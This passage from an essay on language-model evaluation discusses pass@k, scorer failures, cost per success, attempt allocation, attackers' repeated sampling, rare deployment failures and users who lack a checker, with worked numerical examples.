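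A language model that scores answers has a similar problem. The more answers a user samples before keeping the highest-scoring one, the more likely the sample is to include a wrong answer that the scorer badly overrates. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that more samples can make this method worse, and that a majority vote can keep failing however many samples it has. The paper proposes discarding answers that appear too rarely, then choosing among the rest by score. This guards against the scorer's mistakes but can discard correct answers that rarely appear.

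### What each success costs

Even with a sound checker, a success on the thousandth attempt may cost more than it is worth. Pass@k ignores this, because a problem that the model solves on attempt 1 counts the same as one that it solves on attempt *k*. If a model succeeds with probability *p*, each attempt costs *a* and checking it costs *c*, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{a+c}{p}$$

because it takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Suppose a cheap model succeeds 30% of the time at \$0.10 per attempt, and an expensive one succeeds 60% of the time at \$0.50. If checking is free, a success costs about \$0.33 with the cheap model and \$0.83 with the expensive one. If a person has to spend \$2 worth of time on each attempt, the costs are \$7.00 and \$4.17, and the expensive model is the better buy. The case for many attempts with a weak model therefore requires checking to be cheap as well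 as reliable.

People with many problems to solve also have to decide how to divide their attempts. In *Reset-and-Discard (ReD) Improves Coverage at every Budget under Inference Power-Law Scaling*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues propose a measure for this, coverage@cost, which is the expected number of different problems solved for a given total number of attempts. They compare two strategies. One stays with each problem until the model solves it. The other, Reset-and-Discard, moves on after a failure, drops solved problems and returns to the unsolved ones later.

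The difference can be large. Imagine 100 problems, half of which the model solves on 50% of attempts and half on 1%. With 100 attempts in total, the model solves about 25 problems if it tries each one once. If it takes them in random order and stays with each until it is solved, it solves only about three, because the first hard problem is likely to use up most of the attempts.

Staying with each problem also gives diminishing returns. Suppose the share of problems still unsolved after *k* attempts each falls in proportion to 1/√*k*, which means many problems are very hard. The average number of attempts spent on a problem then grows with the square root of the budget, so four times the budget solves only about twice as many problems. Meir and colleagues prove that their method avoids this slowdown and solves the most problems at every budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies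 the same method, notes that the remaining problems get harder each round as solved ones are dropped, and uses this to estimate the growth of pass@k without measuring it in full.

A benchmark can give every model the same budget, in tokens or dollars, instead of the same number of attempts. Otherwise, a model that writes 50,000 tokens per attempt gets far more computation at *k* = 10 than one that writes 1,000. A fixed budget also lets a developer choose between one long attempt and many short ones, as a user would.

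### Attackers who can try again

Repeated attempts matter most when success would be harmful. Suppose a model writes a working attack on a piece of software in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 of 2% understates the risk, because an attacker can generate many attempts and run each one against the software to see whether it works. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one working attack is 87%.

A safety test should count any success within the number of attempts a determined attacker could make, because an attack does the same harm whether it came from sound reasoning or a guess, and whether or not the model could produce it again. This fits the proposal in Section 1 to match the effort of a motivated bad actor. Scoring such a test by consistency would be a serious mistake, since a model that succeeds once in 50 tries would have a pass^k close to zero.

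The right *k* depends on what the attacker can do. If a failed attempt alerts the victim, or if testing each attempt takes months in a laboratory, the attacker will get only a few attempts. An attacker who can't tell a working method from a useless one gains little from having both, unless an expert can pick out the working one for them. In those cases, pass@100 would exaggerate the danger.

### Failures that are rare per use

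The pass@k formula also applies to unwanted behaviour when nobody is trying to cause it, if failures are counted instead of successes. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per use has a 0.1% chance of occurring at least once in a thousand uses, 63% in a million and 99.995% in ten million, where the expected number of failures is ten. If a single agent has to repeat a task without error, its chance of failing at least once is 1 minus pass^k.

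Ordinary testing can miss failures this rare. If a developer runs 100,000 tests and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, since a model with that rate would pass all the tests about 5% of the time. In ten million uses, such a model would fail about 300 times.

Repeating the same test questions may not reveal a model's rare failures. One model might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any request, while another always fails on one request in every million and never on the rest. Their average failure rates are the same. With a thousand test requests, enough repetition will eventually expose the first model's failures, but the second model will almost certainly pass every time. Finding its failures requires testing more distinct requests.

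*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) deals with this by estimating the probability that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour. The worst requests matter most, and a larger set of requests will usually contain worse ones. The paper therefore studies how the highest probability grows with the number of requests, and extrapolates from a small test set to the much larger number that a model receives in use. It suggests that a developer could track this highest probability during deployment and estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

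Another option is to search deliberately for requests that make the model misbehave. The paper notes that such a search can find cases too rare to come up in practice, and can also miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. The forecasts are also limited, because they depend on the test requests resembling those that people will send. If people start using the model for something new, the worst requests may be of a kind missing from the test set.

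### Users with one attempt and no checker

Whenever repeated attempts help someone, something identifies the successful one: a proof kernel, a set of tests, or the software under attack. Most people who ask a model a question have no such check. A patient who asks about a drug interaction can't draw a hundred answers and keep the right one, because the patient lacks the knowledge to recognise it. In their survey of methods, Stroebl and colleagues list perfect checkers as "Not available for most domains".

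This is the critics' best reply, and the formula for weak checkers supports it. Having no checker is like having one that accepts everything. Every attempt is then accepted, right or wrong, so *v* + *f* = 1 and the formula gives *v*, which is pass@1, for every *k*. Choosing at random from a hundred answers has the same chance of success as asking once. A majority vote can do better, but only when the right answer is also the most common one, and the results in Section 2 show how soon the gains stop.

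With a perfect checker, *f* is 0 and the formula becomes pass@k. Most users fall between these extremes. Someone solving an equation can substitute the answer back in, and a programmer can run the code and look for obvious faults. To measure what such users would get, an evaluator can have the model make *k* attempts, choose one using only the check the user would have, and then grade it against the answer key.

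Pass@k on Lean problems measures a result that users can get themselves, since anyone can use Lean to check proofs of a new theorem. On AIME, the score depends on an answer key, which doesn't exist for questions that are still open.
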